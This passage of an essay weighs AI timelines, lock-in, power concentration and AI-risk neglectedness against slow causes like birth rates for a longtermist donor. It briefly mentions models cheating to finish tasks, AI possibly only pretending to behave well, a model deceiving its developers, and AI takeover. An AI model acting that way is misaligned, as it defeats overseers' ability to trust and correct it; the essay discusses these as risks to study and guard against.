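| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert |
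| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of that intelligence explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Whether each doubling in the pace of progress comes sooner than the last depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, then three, then one and a half, and all the later doublings fit into the following year. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, each one takes 12 months. If each requires four times as much, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

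Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software alone can sustain the loop for long if companies' computing power is fixed. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects the limits of today's systems to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. The record so far is too short to show which of the three patterns applies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-time improvement of that kind can look like AI speeding up its own progress.

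The forecasters in the table also answered different questions, and people who discuss superintelligence on podcasts are not a random sample. But their forecasts mostly range from a few years to a couple of decades, and demographic change takes much longer.

### The pre-emption argument

Suppose a slow programme would do 100 units of good if history carried on much as before, but there is a 90% chance that AI transforms society before the programme takes effect, in which case it does no good. Its expected value is then 10 units. To match an equally expensive project that does 100 units of good either way, the slow programme would have to do ten times as much good, or 1,000 units, in the remaining 10% of cases.

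The pre-emption argument is that the programme loses most of its value whether AI goes well or badly. If AI goes well, it could supply the ideas that a shrinking population would have failed to produce, and if it goes badly, there could be nobody left to benefit from a larger population.

Birth rates are the clearest case. A child born in 2027 because of a new policy will be 25, and old enough to start work as a researcher, in 2052. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, the latest in the table, is 12 years before that.

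But the ten-to-one figure can mislead, because few alternatives do the same amount of good whatever happens. Research on controlling advanced AI, for example, might be useless if such AI never arrives. Suppose the research pays off only if AI arrives soon, and the slow programme only if it doesn't. If the chance of AI arriving soon is 90%, the slow programme has to do nine times as much good when it pays off, rather than ten, to match the research. If the chance is 50%, the two have to do equal good when they pay off, and if it is 10%, the research has to do nine times as much as the slow programme.

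The slow programme may also keep some of its value after the transition. Children who grew up healthier would still be healthier. The table gives the factor by which the slow programme has to beat a project that works in every case:

| Chance that AI comes first | Programme keeps none of its value | Programme keeps 20% | Programme keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
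| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If the programme keeps a fifth of its value, the factor never rises above five, however certain the donor is that AI will come first. A donor who is already fairly confident of this should therefore spend less time estimating exactly when AI will arrive and more time estimating how much of the programme's value would remain afterwards.

Pre-emption also weakens the case for some AI safety work. If the outcome to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance happens, a five-year research project that starts next month will finish four years too late. A donor who takes the shortest forecasts seriously should prefer work that helps within months, such as better security at AI companies, over training students who will start their careers in 2032.

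Most slow problems can also wait, which is another reason to put them second. On the fertility path described earlier, the population would take more than 300 years to fall to two billion. If the donor spends the next 15 years on AI and then finds that little has changed, they can turn to birth rates in 2041 with almost all of that time left. If they start with birth rates instead, the chance to influence AI may be gone by the time they turn to it. Geruso and Spears's warning that waiting could make recovery harder is a reason to fund some cheap research now, but not to put off work on AI.

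### Structural work that comes first

The pre-emption argument applies to work that takes effect slowly, but some work on structural forces takes effect quickly. The argument doesn't apply to this work if it does so before the transition and changes how the transition goes.

Reducing rivalry between great powers is the best example. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about timing, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty is necessary for superintelligence to go well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma. If either country slows down, the other could gain by continuing at full speed, and each government may race because it expects the other to.

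Forethought gives reasons for hope. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power, so leaders in both countries would probably want to avoid one. Each country would also have trouble hiding a sudden acceleration from the other's spies, so they would face the same choice repeatedly. That makes cooperation easier because each can respond when the other cheats. The gains from cooperating could also be enormous. Forethought points out that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

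This changes how our donor should think about grants for peace. Earlier estimates of war's effect on the far future mostly considered the deaths and destruction it could cause. But a grant that helps American and Chinese officials verify an agreement on AI chips could be valuable even if the two countries were never going to fight. It reduces mistrust between governments, a risk factor that matters most in the years just before the transition.

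Institutions are a similar case, but here the donor has to be more selective. General improvements to democracy may take a generation. Forethought proposes smaller changes that people could make now, including:

- requiring military AI to come from several suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it;
- testing AI systems for secret loyalties to particular leaders;
- putting expiry dates on major new laws about AI, so that later governments have to renew them;
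- adding a clause to space treaties that makes claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a good precedent for the third idea. Governments created it under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They began negotiating permanent agreements five years later, and these took effect four years after that. An expiry date also makes a law less likely to preserve a mistake the way the US Constitution preserved slavery.

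These are targeted interventions in structural problems, very different from raising a country's growth rate or spreading education in the hope of good effects centuries later. Forethought warns that its ideas are untested and that many may be misguided or even harmful. For instance, helping democratic countries build AI faster might stop an autocracy from dominating the world, but it might also intensify the race.

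### How AI could make choices permanent

The effects of structural change usually fade because people die, children disagree with their parents, and new inventions destabilize whoever holds power. MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought argue that advanced AI could weaken all three pressures, so that choices made around the time it arrives would last almost indefinitely.

A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and store copies of it in many places. The government could then check later systems against the original to keep their interpretation of the rules from changing. A dictator who lived for thousands of years, as a digital copy or through medicine, would leave no opening for a successor in that time. People could also design their successors to share their values, or alter their own minds so that their opinions could never change.

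Space could make an early advantage permanent. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. According to Forethought, whoever first took control of much of that energy could outgrow every rival without fighting a war. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to attack, the way they are first divided could last.

In Tarsney's terms, lock-in would lower the yearly rate at which events cancel an action's effects. Suppose a reform has a 1% chance of being undone each year, so it lasts 100 years on average. If there is also a 10% chance that AI locks it in for a million years, its average duration rises to about 100,000 years, almost all of it from the cases with lock-in.

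For that to happen, the reform must still exist when the lock-in comes. At the same 1% rate, it has a 90% chance of surviving ten years but only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Short AI timelines are therefore good for quick reforms, which have less time to fade before the lock-in, but bad for slow ones.

The mechanisms are still speculative. A regime that never changes might lose to rivals that keep adapting, and people who live for a very long time might get bored with their old opinions. New technology has repeatedly unsettled rulers who seemed secure, and the transition would bring a lot of it. Forethought answers that inventions will eventually run out, which would remove this source of disruption. That may be right, but a regime would first have to survive the upheaval of the transition.

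Lock-in can matter to a donor even if it is unlikely, because even a 10% chance dominated the calculation above. But the donor needs to know which direction is better. Preventing one person from seizing permanent control seems good on almost any view of ethics. Choosing the values that an AI system should enforce forever is much riskier, and a donor choosing permanent values in 1100 or 1500 would have chosen badly.

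### From extinction to concentrated power

Ten years ago, most longtermists who worried about AI feared that it would kill everyone. Many now worry at least as much that a small group of people will use it to take power and keep it. When MacAskill surveyed people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, just ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power for itself. Only 16 people answered, and they may not have been typical even of those at the summit.

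One reason for the change is that AI systems have turned out to understand people fairly well. They can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they misbehave, the motive is often easy to recognise, as when a model cheats to finish a task. This makes AI with completely alien goals seem less likely than it once did. But this evidence doesn't show that a much more capable system would be safe, since a system can understand what people want without caring about it.

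Progress has also been quick but not sudden, so a few ambitious people may have time to plan a coup while legislatures do not have time to prepare. Nobody would have had time to plan one if AI had gone from useless to superintelligent in a few days, and governments might have adapted if it had taken a century. Longtermists have also become more worried about American politics, as the federal government has resisted laws on AI safety and shown less respect for the separation of powers.

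There are good reasons to be cautious about this shift. Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting effect, while past dictatorships have all ended. Longtermists may also have changed their minds for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Concentrated power is easier to explain to the public than extinction, so focusing on it helps build alliances. Boardroom struggles at AI companies have made ambition easier to notice. People also tend to follow colleagues who change their priorities.

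MacAskill argues that the older focus on extinction was partly mistaken anyway. An AI takeover might leave many humans alive, because keeping them alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources. Even if it killed everyone, the AI systems would probably go on to settle space. He estimates a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change how good that life's future is.

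Our donor can't compare the two figures directly. The second counts any event that matters, including those nobody could predict or influence, and MacAskill accepts that the predictable share is smaller. Others also think a takeover would be more likely to kill nearly everyone. But the donor often doesn't have to choose. Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, would help expose both a model that deceives its developers and an executive who secretly plans to misuse it.

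### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett thinks this approach gives too much weight to effects nobody can foresee. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. Voters would reject a ruinous war whose supporters promised benefits over the next billion years. Barnett sees no reason to judge AI policy by a different standard, and prefers to count what AI could do for people alive today.

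Barnett thinks the main harm of delaying AI would be medical, because AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be powerful enough to cure diseases and perhaps ageing. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so the total would be closer to 600 million, even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived.

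With eight billion people alive, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million present lives on average. A year's delay loses at most 60 million, so it has to cut the risk by at least 0.75 points to break even. Barnett accepts a one-year delay for a ten-point cut, which saves 800 million lives and loses 60 million, but rejects a ten-year delay for a one-point cut, which saves 80 million and loses 600 million. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its early years, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 points per year of delay.

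So even someone who ignores future generations could support a delay that made AI much safer. Barnett doubts that any delay would do so. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, and sees no evidence that today's models are only pretending to behave well.

That record is encouraging as long as people can still fix the problem after the first serious failure. They can after a plane crash, but might not be able to after a successful takeover. One commenter also pointed out that society adapts more easily to gradual change than to very fast change. If technology becomes safe through experience, that is a reason to want more time between generations of AI.

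Barnett's strongest point is that anyone who justifies delay by its effects on the far future has to show that it puts humanity on a lastingly better path, and doesn't merely postpone the same transition. This is close to Ord's distinction between an advancement and an enhancement. If the same companies build the same systems ten years later, the delay changes only when the transition happens. The delay has a lasting effect if people use the time to solve a safety problem or to stop one group from taking control, and the lock-in argument explains how that effect could persist.

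Barnett's scepticism doesn't strengthen the case for focusing on structural forces, since it counts equally against long-run predictions about growth or birth rates. Our donor could accept everything Barnett writes about delay and still fund safety research, because most of that research doesn't require anyone to slow AI development.

### Is AI risk still neglected?

The case for AI safety once relied heavily on how few people worked on it, but the field is now less neglected. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, which steers more of its readers towards the field. As the field grows rapidly, diminishing returns should steadily reduce what one more person can add.

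However, the number of people working on AI risk would have to grow a lot to reverse the ranking. By Ord's estimates, AI carries about six times as much existential risk as great-power war, and Clare estimated that 13,000 people work on the most relevant issues in war. If the two problems are equally tractable, about 78,000 people would have to work on existential risks from AI before an extra person did more good on war. The older estimate of how many people work on those risks was 400. Even if Ord has overstated the risk from AI by a factor of ten, 7,800 people would have to work on it.

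Neglectedness also depends on how much effort goes into making AI more powerful. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Ord thought the world spent $100 million on existential risk in 2020, which would pay for that much AI use for fewer than 170 researchers. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth a day.

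This gap could widen as AI does more of the research. If Cotra is right that researchers at Anthropic now do about ten times as much work, safety researchers elsewhere need similar tools just to keep up. Companies could give their own safety teams the same advantage, but outsiders can't tell to what extent they do this. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion.

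MacAskill guesses that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into work on AI-enabled concentration of power. If the two problems are anywhere near equally important and tractable, the next grant should go to work on concentration of power, because it is far more neglected.

Small projects can still matter. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a person's working year. It persuaded many people to shorten their forecasts, including some who follow AI for a living. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Better forecasts alone don't make anyone safer, but few grants for economic growth or birth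 rates could change as many informed people's minds with half a year of work.
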